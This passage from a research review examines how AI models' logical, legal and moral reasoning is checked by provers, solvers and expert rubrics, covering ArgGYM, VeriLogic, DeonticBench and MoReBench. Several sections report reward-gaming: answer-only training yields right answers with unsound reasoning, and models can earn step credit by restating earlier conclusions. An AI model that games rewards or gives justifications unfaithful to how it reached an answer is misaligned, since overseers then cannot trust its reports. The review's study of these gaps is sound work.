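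The model did not learn one kind of construction task, in which the answer must give one fact priority over another under a convention that ranks an argument by its weakest part. In the archive, this would be like settling a conflict by treating the report of Alice's rescue as more reliable than the record of her apprenticeship. The engine rewarded 1 of 2,480 attempts during training, and no test answer solved such a case before or after training. If GRPO's groups had eight answers each, then in 309 of the 310 groups every answer earned the same reward, so those groups taught the model nothing.

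Deveci and colleagues also tested the model on thirteen outside benchmarks. Its score on BoardgameQA, a test with explicit rules and priorities written in English, rose 1.1 points from 92.8%. The score rose 4.4 points on the deepest problems and fell 1.2 points on the shallowest. On Belief-R, which tests whether a model withdraws a conclusion when new evidence calls for it, the model almost never did so before or after training.

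The losses are more troubling because they are in skills that the training was supposed to exercise. Accuracy fell by 2.0 points on LogicBench's 440 yes/no questions about defeasible reasoning, with drops of 6.7 points on one type of reasoning about exceptions and 6.3 points on reasoning about priorities. Each of these two types is a small part of the 440, so a handful of questions could account for the drops. Still, these results show no sign that practice with symbolic priorities made the model better at handling priorities in prose.

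Some of the gains outside ArgGYM came from the model finishing more of its answers before running out of space. It scored 5.4 points higher on a set of hard science questions, but on the questions where neither version ran out of space, it scored only 1.9 points higher, which could be chance. The same effect may explain part of the improvement on ArgGYM.

These results come from one model, one training run and one reward design. The overall gain was 32.9 points (95% interval 30.5 to 35.3), but the interval doesn't cover variation between training runs. There was no answer-only control, so the experiment shows that a model can learn these tasks from an engine's rewards, but not how much checking the structure added. A suitable control would reward only the questions that ask for a claim's status, which are the closest to verdicts, and then test the model on derivations and diagnoses.

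### Arguing for a claim, against it and for "unknown"

*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary deductive logic, which has no exceptions or priorities. Each question gives premises and a statement, and the answer is True, False or Unknown. In one example, the premises imply that a man called Elian does not lack refinement, that he either lacks refinement or has good taste, and that he cannot have both good and bad taste. He therefore has good taste, so the statement "Elian has bad taste" is False.

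Before answering, the model writes three lines of argument, or paths. In one it argues that the statement is true, in another that it is false, and in the third that the premises don't settle it (Unknown). It ends each path by accepting or rejecting that path's claim. If the model claims to have proved the statement or its negation, the path must include a proof in Lean. The third path has no proof to check, and failing to prove either the statement or its negation doesn't establish Unknown. That would take two countermodels, one in which the statement holds and one in which it doesn't, but VeriLogic doesn't require them.

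The whole response earns a reward for the right answer and the right format. Each path also earns its own reward, with up to three parts. Suppose the statement is true and the model answers True, but Lean rejects the proof.

| Path | Its conclusion | Agrees with the correct answer | Lean accepts a proof | Consistent with the final answer and proof result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the statement | Accept | 1 | 0 | 0 |
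| Against it | Reject | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unknown | Reject | 1 | n/a | 1 |

An answer-and-format reward would give this response full marks. Here the path for the statement loses two of its three parts, and the loss affects only the words in that path:

advantage of a token = advantage of the whole response + λ × advantage of its path

where λ sets the weight of the path rewards. GRPO computes each path's advantage by comparing it with the same path in the model's other responses to the question. The path against a true statement can never contain a valid proof if the premises are consistent. Every response gets the same zero for that part, so it has no effect on the training.

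### How much of VeriLogic's gain comes from checking

The figures below are for Qwen3-8B, averaged over six logic benchmarks with 1,700 questions in total. Formalisation means translating the premises and the statement into Lean.

| Setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before formalisation, no training | 80.70% |
| After formalisation, no training | 90.00% |
| Formalisation and random reward | 91.94% |
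| Formalisation and answer-and-format reward | 92.70% |
| The same with path-specific rewards | 93.67% |
| Full system, with repair at test time | 96.53% |

Translation accounts for 9.2 of the 15.8 points gained, before any training. Repair, in which Lean returns its error messages and the model gets up to three more attempts at a failed proof, adds 2.9 points. Training adds the remaining 3.7.

The random-reward run shows that little of even this gain depended on what the reward measured. Each response received a random number between 0 and 1 as its reward, and accuracy still rose by 1.94 points. Rewarding right answers and correct format added only another 0.76 points, or about 13 questions. Chen and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the improvement comes partly from a reward suited to the task. The evidence is weak, since a different random seed could plausibly shift the score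 by as much. The same is true of the 0.97 points that the path rewards added.

They also tried misplacing the path rewards. Swapping the rewards between the path for the statement and the path against it cut accuracy to 72.75%. Attaching each path's reward to a random stretch of text gave 86.86%, and spreading it over the whole response gave 90.76%. All three results are below the run without path rewards. Path rewards evidently have a strong influence on the model, but swapping them trains it to argue for the wrong side, so the 20-point loss in that run is weak evidence of how much correct placement helps.

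None of these runs isolates Lean's contribution to the training. A path can receive the first part of its reward for agreeing with the correct answer, which needs no proof checker. Isolating Lean's contribution would require a run that keeps the three paths and that part of the reward but removes everything that depends on Lean. If that run also reached about 93.7%, the benefit would come from arguing each side separately.

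Accuracy also doesn't show how often a right answer rests on a valid proof. If the model still has no valid proof after its last repair, the system uses the answer from its three paths, which is scored only on its label. Lean accepted 42.3% of proofs at the first attempt and 76.4% after the last repair. Those figures measure the effect of repair rather than training, and they don't separate proofs behind right answers from the rest. Unprovable questions don't explain the shortfall, because the test set includes a True or False question only if Lean has already accepted a proof of its answer. VeriLogic does show that checked proofs can help a model reach right answers, most clearly at test time.

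### Proof validity before and after training

In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on logic questions from ProverQA, once with a reward for the answer and its format, and once with a reward that also depends on a formal prover. ArgGYM and VeriLogic lack this comparison. In the second run, the model writes each step as a conclusion, with the rule and premises that support it. A right answer earns 1 if every step passes and 0.3 if any step fails. The results are for the hard questions, and the last column divides the second by the first.

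| Training | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning | Sound share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 9.0% | 20% |
| Answer and format | 91.3% | 22.0% | 24% |
| Prover-checked steps | 93.0% | 76.1% | 82% |

Answer-only training almost doubled the number of right answers but barely changed the proportion backed by sound reasoning. Sound reasoning became more common, as one would expect from Wen and colleagues' theorem, but right answers with flawed reasoning also rose, from 37% of all outputs to 69%. The experiment left out questions whose answer was "uncertain", so the model chose between only two answers.

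This is the clearest evidence so far that training can produce right answers without sound reasoning, though it has two weaknesses. Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether the reasoning was sound. The two trained models also wrote in different formats, and a judge may approve a list of labelled steps more readily than free-flowing text. The gap was smaller on a second kind of puzzle, about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With eight people per puzzle, about half of the answer-only model's right answers had sound reasoning, compared with 83% of the other model's.

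Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a system called PROOF-R1 on ProverQA in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*. During training, a solver tests each step as part of a growing proof, and later steps can build only on conclusions that have passed. The table gives the share of right answers and the share of steps that correctly apply the rule they name.

| Model and test | Right answers, before and after | Correct steps, before and after |
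|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ProverQA | 46.3%, 54.0% | 9.2%, 23.0% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, ProverQA | 71.8%, 89.3% | 52.5%, 87.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, FOLIO | 88.9%, 90.9% | 38.9%, 59.7% |

On FOLIO, a set of logic problems not used in training, the answers improved by 2 points and the steps by 21. Measuring only the accuracy of the answers would have suggested that the training had almost no effect.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version close to an answer-only control. It dropped the reward for passing the solver's checks but kept the format and the credit for right answers, which went only to steps that the final answer relied on. For Qwen3-8B on the hard questions, right answers fell from 92.6% to 90.3%, while correct steps fell from 90.2% to 57.7%. Both versions wrote in the same format and a solver scored them, so this result supports the one from the prover-checked training without sharing its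 two weaknesses. The checks also look reliable, because when a second solver rechecked outputs from another of the models, the two solvers agreed on all 30,934 steps on which they reached a decision.

These are rates per step, so they don't give the share of right answers with a fully valid proof. If failures were independent, about half of all five-step proofs would be fully valid at a rate of 87%. The true share is probably higher, because a step that relies on a failed one also fails, so failures cluster in the same proofs.

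A model rewarded for valid steps can collect credit by restating what it has already established. Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, prevent this by rewarding a step only if it follows from the premises but not from the earlier steps alone. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with these step rewards solved 73.7% of a set of grid puzzles, compared with 66.1% for a control that used the same prompt and format but was rewarded only for its answers. Results varied by about half a percentage point between three runs, so checking the steps improved the answers in this experiment.

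The figures for step validity are harder to interpret. In the fully trained model's output, 99% of the steps that the solver could parse were valid, even in the puzzles the model got wrong. But the solver checks steps against the model's own translation of the clues, so a model that mistranslates a clue can reach a wrong answer through valid steps. Ali and colleagues report validity only for models trained with versions of their step reward, so the 99% can't be compared with a figure for a model rewarded only for its answers.

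*LogicReward* (Xu, Fei and colleagues, 2025) used the theorem prover Isabelle to select well-reasoned solutions for training. People then checked the reasoning in 100 correct answers from each of several models. The LogicReward model's reasoning was sound 11 points more often than Qwen3-8B's and 25 points more often than DeepSeek-R1-8B's. With 100 answers per model, the 11-point gap could easily be partly luck. The finished models also differ in more than the reward.

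When a program checks reasoning to assign the reward, training may improve only the parts of the reasoning that the program checks. *Rubric as Reward* compares five rewards on 166 hard logic questions and finds that models with almost the same accuracy can differ substantially in the quality of their reasoning. Training tended to make models better on criteria that a program could verify, such as the validity of steps, and worse on those that needed judgment, such as whether the reasoning was complete.

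For normative questions, it matters whether a model can recognise that the rules don't settle a case. *Logic-Verified GRPO* reports that a 3-billion-parameter model correctly identified 41.7% of Unknown cases before training, 38.9% after answer-only training and 55.6% after training with solver-checked steps, although both kinds of training raised overall accuracy. That would fit the idea that an answer-only reward encourages a model to commit to a conclusion. But the three percentages match 15, 14 and 20 cases out of 36, so the decline under answer-only training may be a difference of only one question.

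## How existing models do when a machine checks their reasons

Researchers have also tested models as released, with no extra training on certificates or against an engine. In some tests, a program grades only the verdict. In others, the model must turn the rules into code that a program can run, and in a few, the program grades the structure of the argument. A high score is good evidence of sound reasons only when the program checks the argument.

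### Verdicts about obligation and permission

In standard deontic logic, obligation implies permission, so if Alice must sign the archive's register, then she may sign it. This is logically equivalent to its contrapositive, that if she may not sign, then it isn't the case that she must. Anyone who accepts one step should therefore accept the other. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o and four other models on eleven patterns of this kind, scoring only whether the model correctly judged that a conclusion follows. Most of the models often rejected the step from obligation to permission while accepting its contrapositive.

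The wording of the problems explains part of this apparent inconsistency. In one problem, the premise is that you must look after your health, and the conclusion is that you "can choose to" do so. GPT-4o rejected the step because "can choose to" suggests that looking after your health is optional. That is a sensible reading of the English, but the scoring marks the verdict wrong and counts it as a failure of logic.

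A model can also lose marks for applying textbook logic correctly. In standard deontic logic, an obligation to post a letter implies an obligation to post it or burn it, because posting the letter satisfies both. Most people find this inference absurd, and philosophers call it Ross's paradox. Ozeki and colleagues follow intuition and mark it invalid in their answer key, but the models tend to accept it. GPT-4o scored 84.2% on the eleven patterns with no examples and 97.0% when the prompt included a solved example of each. The improvement may come as much from learning the test's conventions as from learning logic.

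Verdicts also depended on content. On problems with the same logical forms, GPT-4o was right 94.0% of the time when the sentences agreed with common sense and 72.3% of the time when they contradicted it, as in "It is not obligatory to care for your children".

Verdicts can still show which rules a model is using if the problems are chosen well. *ModalBench* has 1,500 problems in five modal logics, including the deontic logic D, in which whatever is obligatory is also permitted. Three models scored between 73% and 91% when they reasoned step by step. They did worst, at 65% to 75%, in the logic K, which makes the fewest assumptions. In K, they over-applied a principle that the logic lacks, by up to 56 percentage points. In normative terms, the principle is that whatever is permitted ought to be permitted. A model that relies on it is adding a rule it wasn't given, like a model that supplies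 the archive's missing priority.

The Wason selection task comes closer to falsification, because participants must pick the cases that could reveal a violation. Suppose everyone who enters the archive must sign the register. Four cards each describe one visitor, with whether they entered on one side and whether they signed on the other. The visible sides read "entered", "did not enter", "signed" and "did not sign". Only the "entered" and "did not sign" cards could reveal a violation, but people often choose "entered" and "signed". They may be looking for cases that confirm the rule, or just picking the cards that match its words.

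A rule with a negation can distinguish seeking confirmation from matching words. If the rule is that visitors who enter must not carry a lamp, someone seeking confirmation turns over the "no lamp" card, while someone matching words turns over the "lamp" card, which is the correct one. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that models, like people, do better when the rule is a norm than when it is a description, and that their mistakes resemble word matching. A model could therefore pick the right cards for the lamp rule without understanding what would violate it.

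Building a countermodel is harder to fake, because the language model has to produce the possible situation itself. Deveci and colleagues mention LogicSkills, a benchmark that tests countermodel building separately from translating sentences into symbols and judging whether an argument is valid.

### Statutes turned into programs

Real statutes are much longer than the archive's regulations, and a model that translates them into code produces something a reader can inspect. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) collects 6,232 tasks on US federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. The model gets the text of the rules and the facts of a case. It either answers directly or writes a program in Prolog, a language in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives what follows. Either way, the score depends only on the final answer.

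The table shows the best result among the eight main models on the hard tasks. The first two rows show accuracy, and the others show macro-F1, which averages a model's scores for the two possible answers. A coin toss scores about 50 on macro-F1 if both answers are equally common.

| Domain | All tasks | Hard tasks | Best direct answer | Best with Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed | 100 | 35 | 41.2 | 44.4 |
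| Baggage fees | 300 | 80 | 37.8 | 90.8 |
| Tax, yes or no | 276 | 30 | 70.0 | 52.7 |
| Immigration appeals | 242 | 28 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Housing law | 5,314 | 78 | 32.1 | 46.8 |

Having the models write a program greatly improved their scores on baggage fees, where the difficulty is mostly arithmetic, but lowered them on two of the three yes/no domains. The hard sets are small, and many of the scores have margins of error of 15 points or more. The models all date from 2025, so current ones may well do better.

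Dou and colleagues compared failed programs with reference programs on cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 never solved. In housing law, more than 93% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. In the tax calculations, the most common error was to choose the right rule but encode the facts wrongly, for example by giving someone the wrong filing status. The comparison covered only wrong answers, and nobody counted how often a program that gave the right answer had used the wrong rule.

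Such programs are easy to write. A one-line program for the archive might permit every apprentice to enter. It runs without errors and returns PERMITTED for Alice, but it encodes the opposite of r1. Tax amounts are harder to get right by accident, but a program that wrongly omits the income limit on a deduction still computes the correct tax for everyone below the limit.

The reference programs have the same weakness. A language model wrote them, and each one passed if it ran and its answer matched the known one. If the first attempt failed, the model got a second. People checked only a sample. On yes/no questions, a program whose answer is no better than a coin toss would pass within two attempts 75% of the time. Running each program on edited facts, such as an apprentice with no emergency, would catch many of these errors and take little work, because the program already exists.

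Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tried another safeguard on the 100 tax calculations. They sampled two programs from the same model and accepted an answer only if both programs gave it. They also tried giving the model a correct, handwritten encoding of the statutes, so that it had to encode only the facts. Each cell shows the number of right answers, wrong answers and unanswered cases.

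| Method | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 48 / 52 / 0 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 76 / 24 / 0 |
| Program written by the model | 39 / 31 / 30 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 53 / 13 / 34 |
| Two such programs that agree | 26 / 5 / 69 | 65 / 9 / 26 | 31 / 5 / 64 |
| Statutes encoded by hand | 87 / 8 / 5 | 81 / 13 / 6 | 86 / 9 / 5 |

Requiring agreement removed many wrong answers, but between 12% and 16% of the accepted answers were still wrong. Two programs from one model can share a misreading of the statute. Requiring agreement between different methods worked better for GPT-4.1, whose direct answer was right all 47 times it matched its answer from the hand-encoded statutes. For o3, the same combination left 5 wrong answers out of 56.

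The last row suggests that encoding the rules is harder than encoding the facts, at least for GPT-4.1, which went from 39 right answers to 87. The comparison isn't clean, because the model was also given five similar cases that people had encoded. The remaining errors in that row must come from encoding the facts, since the rules were correct.

One clear advantage of programs over written reasoning is that the answer comes from executing the program, so an auditor who reads it sees the steps that led from the encoded rules to the answer. Jurayj and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer programs for tax, even apart from accuracy. But a program can faithfully show how the system got its answer and still misstate the law.

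Long statutes also create a search problem, because most provisions have nothing to do with the case. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) puts the statute in a file and lets the model search it with ordinary command-line tools. On the hard tax calculations, GPT-5.2 rose from 30% to 60% with the better of the two main tool setups, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 36% to 54%. Open-source models had mixed results under the same conditions, although the paper concludes that they get worse. Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% to 11%, while the larger Qwen3.5-397B rose from 53% to 77%, the highest score of all. About a quarter of the open-source models' attempts with this setup ran past the ten-minute limit and were counted as wrong, so slowness explains some of the decline.

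Scores also depend heavily on the test conditions. GPT-5.1 answered 16% of the hard tax calculations correctly without tools in DeonticBench and 54% in the follow-up. Comparing scores within one paper is therefore much safer than comparing them between the two.

In *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026), legal experts rather than a model encoded the bankruptcy statutes that determine which property a debtor can keep. One exemption protects up to $4,450 in a motor vehicle. A solver finds the best legal assignment of exemptions to assets, which gets harder with each added asset because assets draw on shared limits. In one task, the model lists every exemption that applies to each asset, so the solver can check the model's choice of rules as well as the final sum. Researchers can also supply the right answers to earlier steps and test a later step by itself.

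Servantez and colleagues ran 13 models on 9,765 problems and found that performance drops sharply only when the chain of reasoning is long or the case contains obfuscating statements. To keep the answers objective, they left out provisions that require judgment, such as exemptions for property that is "reasonably necessary", so the results cover only the part of the law that a solver can settle.

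### How ArgGYM represents an argument

ArgGYM, a benchmark by Deveci and colleagues whose engine was also used for training, checks far more of the argument than the statute tests do. It uses the ASPIC+ framework. A case contains preferences, premises that are either certain or open to attack, and rules that are either strict (without exceptions) or defeasible (allowing exceptions).

The engine builds arguments by applying rules to premises, and to the conclusions of other rules, for as long as it can. In the archive, one argument runs from Alice's apprenticeship through r1 to "Alice must stay out", and another runs from the rescue through r2 to "Alice may enter". The engine then looks for attacks, which include Pollock's rebutting and undercutting defeaters. The two arguments about Alice rebut each other, and a notice suspending r1 would undercut the argument for staying out. A third kind,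 undermining, targets a premise, as when a witness denies that there is a rescue.

An attack succeeds only if the preferences allow it. Since r2 outranks r1, the argument for entry defeats the argument for staying out, and the reverse attack fails. To decide which arguments to accept, the engine starts with those that nothing defeats and rejects the arguments they defeat. It then accepts any argument whose defeaters have all been rejected, and repeats this until nothing changes. A claim is justified if the engine accepts an argument for it, overruled if the engine rejects every argument for it, and undecided otherwise. In the archive example without the priority, both claims are undecided.

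The repetition matters because a defeated argument can later succeed. Suppose a notice suspends r2. The argument for entry then fails, and the ban on apprentices applies again, even though nobody has added support for it. If better evidence then shows that the notice is forged, Alice may enter after all. A model that compares only the two rules most obviously in conflict will get such cases wrong.

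ArgGYM also varies the method for comparing arguments with several steps. Suppose the only evidence of a rescue is an alarm bell, and the rule "an alarm means an emergency" ranks below r1. Under the "last-link" principle, only the final rules count, so r2 beats r1 and Alice may enter. Under the "weakest-link" principle, the alarm rule also counts, so the argument for entry can lose. Two further conventions, elitist and democratic, determine how to compare sets of rules.

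The benchmark has twelve tasks at fifteen levels of structural complexity under four combinations of these conventions, with two cases for each, or 1,440 cases in total. Premises have meaningless names like "ko9", so a model can't guess the answer from a word such as "emergency". Deveci and colleagues recomputed the cases with a second, independently written engine and got the same status for every claim.

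In four of the six construction tasks, the model must add preferences that give certain claims a requested status, overturn an accepted claim, defend an attacked one, or overturn one claim while defending another. The other two require a counter-argument, with different rules about what the model may add. The table shows how often two models got the whole answer right on the six analysis tasks, with the average partial score in brackets.

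| Task | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a description into formal premises and rules | 99.2 (97.5) | 22.5 (64.1) |
| Give the full derivation of an accepted claim | 85.8 (94.3) | 50.0 (60.1) |
| Diagnose why a claim fails | 57.5 (93.6) | 39.2 (86.6) |
| Give the status of several claims | 61.7 (97.1) | 35.8 (88.7) |
| Decide acceptance under other standards | 98.3 (99.8) | 22.5 (82.2) |
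| Predict which claims a change affects, and how | 86.7 (98.3) | 15.0 (71.8) |

### What models get wrong in ArgGYM

Across all twelve tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash got 82.4% of cases completely right, compared with 62.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 45.0% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The best open model with fewer than 30 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-27B, reached 39.3%, and several of the smallest models scored below 4%. Deveci and colleagues did not test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary GPT models.

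To diagnose a failed claim, the model must give its status, every point where its support breaks down, what defeats it there, and whether the attack undermines, rebuts or undercuts. Sometimes it must also explain why a counter-attack on the defeater fails. Gemini 3.8 Flash was much better at derivations, the counterpart of proof certificates, than at complete diagnoses, the counterpart of falsification certificates, as one might expect from the small models in NormWorlds-CF. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better at diagnoses (60.8%) than at derivations (58.3%), so refuting isn't always harder. Qwen3.5-27B scored 39.2% on diagnoses, so a larger model can write some complete ones from instructions alone, without the dedicated training that NormWorlds-CF's small model needed.

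Layout errors explain almost none of the gap between partial and full scores. Deveci and colleagues examined 11,671 failed answers to the six analysis tasks, from 20 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Only 6 answers were correct but in the wrong layout. In 82.6% of the failures, the model stated at least one wrong judgment, such as calling a claim justified when it was overruled. About 17% fit neither description. The zeros in NormWorlds-CF raise the same question, since models may have understood the cases but written their answers in the wrong form.

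Models' errors cluster in certain cases. In 45 of the 47 comparisons that Deveci and colleagues made, models got more complete answers right than they would have if their errors were independent. Independent errors could still produce a score close to Qwen3.5-27B's 35.8%, since a model that is right about 88.7% of claims would get nine in a row right only 34% of the time. On the status task, wrong answers were associated with long derivations and with claims whose correct status was "undecided". Qwen3.5-27B's full score on this task fell from 72.5% on the five simplest levels to 10.0% on the five most complex, while its partial score fell only from 95.1 to 84.5.

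In a normative case, "undecided" corresponds to a conflict that the rules don't settle. A model that labels such a conflict as settled but gives every other claim the right status still gets a high partial score.

Gemini 3.8 Flash's overall score rose from 61.5% to 82.4% when it reasoned for longer, but its score for complete diagnoses was 57.5% at all three reasoning settings. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 73.3% of diagnoses under the weakest-link principle and only 28.3% under last-link, although weakest-link was harder for most models overall. Random errors would not produce this pattern. The models may misjudge one type of case in the same way, or they may interpret one of the task's conventions differently from its designers. For instance, models must give the attacked conclusion in a rebuttal but the attacked rule in an undercut, and an answer that confuses the two could count as a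 wrong judgment. Sorting the failures by type of attack would help distinguish these explanations.

Scoring rules affect results on the two counter-argument tasks, which use the same 120 cases. In both, the model must overturn a claim and establish its opposite, but in one it may also add strict rules. Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 86.7% of cases when it could not add strict rules and in 60.0% when it could. An answer fails automatically if it is more than twice as long as the shortest known solution, and allowing strict rules makes that solution shorter. If it shrinks from three additions to two, the limit drops from six to four, so an effective counter-argument with five additions would pass without strict rules but fail with them. Some of the failures may therefore be successful refutations that are too long. Other models did better when they could add strict rules, including Qwen3.5-9B,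 which rose from 20.8% to 44.2%.

Models with similar scores on LogicBench, an easier test that marks answers to logic questions, can score very differently on ArgGYM. Twelve combinations of model and setting all scored between 81.7% and 85.5% on LogicBench but between 1.3% and 39.3% on ArgGYM. Part of the difference comes from ArgGYM's formal notation and strict marking, so it doesn't isolate the value of checking structure. Still, LogicBench scores alone wouldn't have shown how differently these models handle a whole argument.

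### Explanations in ordinary language

People usually want reasons in prose, which a logic engine can't check until someone translates it into formulas. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026), a language model translates the premises, the explanation and the conclusion, and the theorem prover Isabelle tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the explanation together. If the proof fails, the model receives the failed step and revises its explanation, up to three times.

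One of the 103 test cases concerns a feverish, confused patient who refuses a simple life-saving treatment. The conclusion is that you ought to treat the patient. The explanation given is that respect for autonomy would normally be a reason not to treat, but a refusal made without mental competence doesn't express an autonomous choice. This undercuts the reason against treatment, while the reason for treatment remains.

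GPT-4o produced a passing explanation in 80 of 103 cases (77.67%) when the prover used a deontic logic in which obligation implies permission. Both models tested did worse with first-order logic, which has no such principle built in, so whether an explanation passes depends partly on which logic the prover uses.

A false explanation can pass, because its own statements count as premises. Farjami and colleagues check that the formulas don't contradict one another, but not that the explanation is true. If the model had written "Doctors must always give life-saving treatment", the conclusion would follow just as well, and the explanation could pass unless that claim contradicted another premise. In a rule world, the solver would reject the invented rule because it isn't on the list. A real case in medical ethics has no such list, so someone has to judge whether the principle is acceptable.

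## Moral dilemmas judged by experts and other models

Suppose the archive is on fire, Alice's colleague is trapped inside, and no regulation covers the case. Alice is untrained and might need rescue herself. Thoughtful people could disagree about whether she should go in, and a solver cannot compute a verdict without agreed rules.

Researchers who work with dilemmas like this grade the reasoning instead. They compare it with a list of points that experts think a good answer should cover, or they cross-examine the model about its argument. Another language model usually does the grading, so the results depend on how reliable that model is.

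### Moral performance and moral competence

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues distinguish moral performance (producing morally appropriate outputs) from moral competence (producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations). Co-author Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026), "You can perform well but not understand." He doesn't believe current AI systems are morally competent but thinks future ones might be.

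The "facsimile problem" makes competence hard to test. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* that nothing in a language model's architecture guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning in the answer. The model may only be reproducing patterns from its training data. A written justification is also an output, so a model that only reproduces patterns could still produce a valid one. Competence is therefore closer to having a justification that is both valid and faithful to the process that produced the answer.

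Haas and colleagues recommend testing models on questions they can't have seen before, such as a case in which artificial insemination makes a father his own half-brother. They also recommend varying each question in ways that should change the verdict and ways that shouldn't. For example, lying to a spouse is more acceptable when it protects a surprise party, but not when it happens on a Monday. The paired edits in NormWorlds-CF use the same idea, but here people have to decide which edits are relevant. Where cultures disagree about relevance, no test will settle the disagreement, and Haas and colleagues suggest that culturally specific evaluations may be necessary.

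According to *Position* (2026), earlier work has mainly tested whether models reproduce human values, with little study of whether they can identify and correctly apply moral principles.

### A checklist in place of a certificate

*MoReBench* (2025) tries to grade moral reasoning rather than verdicts, using 1,000 dilemmas. In 586 of them the model advises a person, for instance on whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked. In the other 414 the model has to act, for instance as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy, nearly two thirds with doctorates, wrote 23,018 grading criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma, and a second expert reviewed every list.

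The experts gave each criterion a weight, from +3 for a critically important point to −3 for a critically detrimental one. On the scale that the paper describes,

score = 100 × (weight of good points made + weight of bad points avoided) / total weight

where every weight counts as a positive number. For Alice and the fire, a short checklist might give +3 for seeing that she could become a second casualty, +2 for weighing that risk against her colleague's chances, +1 for asking how far away the fire brigade is, and −2 for treating the access rules as decisive. An answer that makes the first and third points and avoids the bad one earns 6 of the 8 available points, or 75. It can do so whether it tells Alice to go in or to stay out.

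To check whether the criteria favour one conclusion, experts wrote high-quality answers on both sides of 30 dilemmas. The two sides scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that could easily be chance. Experts also wrote deliberately weaker answers, which scored lower.

The main results come from 14 models' thinking traces, the reasoning they write before replying, on 500 of the dilemmas.

| What the criteria assess | Share of all criteria | Average satisfied | Lowest and highest model |
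|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant considerations | 39% | 52.7% | 32.1%, 69.1% |
| Clear process | 13% | 53.6% | 32.1%, 71.0% |
| Logical process | 24% | 47.9% | 26.9%, 65.1% |
| Helpful outcome | 16% | 50.1% | 27.0%, 71.1% |
| Harmless outcome | 8% | 81.1% | 72.0%, 85.5% |

The paper's text reports averages of 48.0% for a clear process, 41.5% for a logical one and 77.5% for harmless outcomes, which are lower than the averages in its results table. In both the text and the table, models do best at avoiding harm and worst at explaining how competing considerations fit together. Avoiding harm is also the easiest of the five criteria to meet, since a trace can do so by giving no advice.

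Larger models did not reliably beat smaller ones from the same family, perhaps because smaller models write out more of their reasoning and so mention more of the points on the checklist. Scores were almost unrelated to results on mathematics, coding and general reasoning tests. Moral reasoning could be a separate skill, but it could equally be that the checklist measures the thoroughness of a trace more than good judgment.

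In a smaller set of 150 dilemmas, the prompt specifies which of five moral theories to apply, which brings the task closer to a rule world. Models averaged 65.9% with Kantian ethics and 64.8% with utilitarianism, but only 58.0% with Aristotle's virtue ethics and 56.7% with David Gauthier's contractarianism, which grounds morality in agreements between self-interested people. So the task remained difficult even when models were given the theory.

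### Are the models weak, or the criteria too narrow?

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the low scores come largely from the test. The experts listed what a good answer should contain, whereas the models had to write an answer and lost marks for any listed item they left out. Zhu and Lazar gave models the experts' task on 100 of the dilemmas and measured how much of the experts' list each model's list covered.

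| Model | Expert criteria captured by the model's list | Score of the model's written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4 |

The first column is good evidence that the models can recognise which considerations matter, and that an answer can omit a point the model would have recognised. But a 3-billion-parameter model scores within a few points of Gemini 2.5 Pro on lists and 17 points below it on answers. Apparently even small models can name considerations, but using them in an argument is harder. Zhu and Lazar also treat the two as different tasks.

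The models also listed more than twice as many considerations that the other group missed as the experts did. Roughly four fifths of that surplus falls under practical wisdom and framing or under acknowledging uncertainty, and includes items such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Zhu and Lazar concede that some of these items may not be moral considerations. The experts had slightly more unique points than the models on consequences, harms and benefits.

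Their more serious challenge concerns the wording of the criteria. Under MoReBench's instructions, experts should write criteria that most good answers would satisfy, without tying them to one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria for the public dilemmas against this instruction and propose rewrites, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. The rewrites changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 for the same answers.

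Some of the original criteria were too demanding. When an expert and a model made nearly the same point, the expert's version often added a condition, such as requiring a solution to be both "suitable and humane". Across 5,181 matched pairs, answers met the expert's criterion 81.4% of the time and the model's criterion 89.4% of the time.

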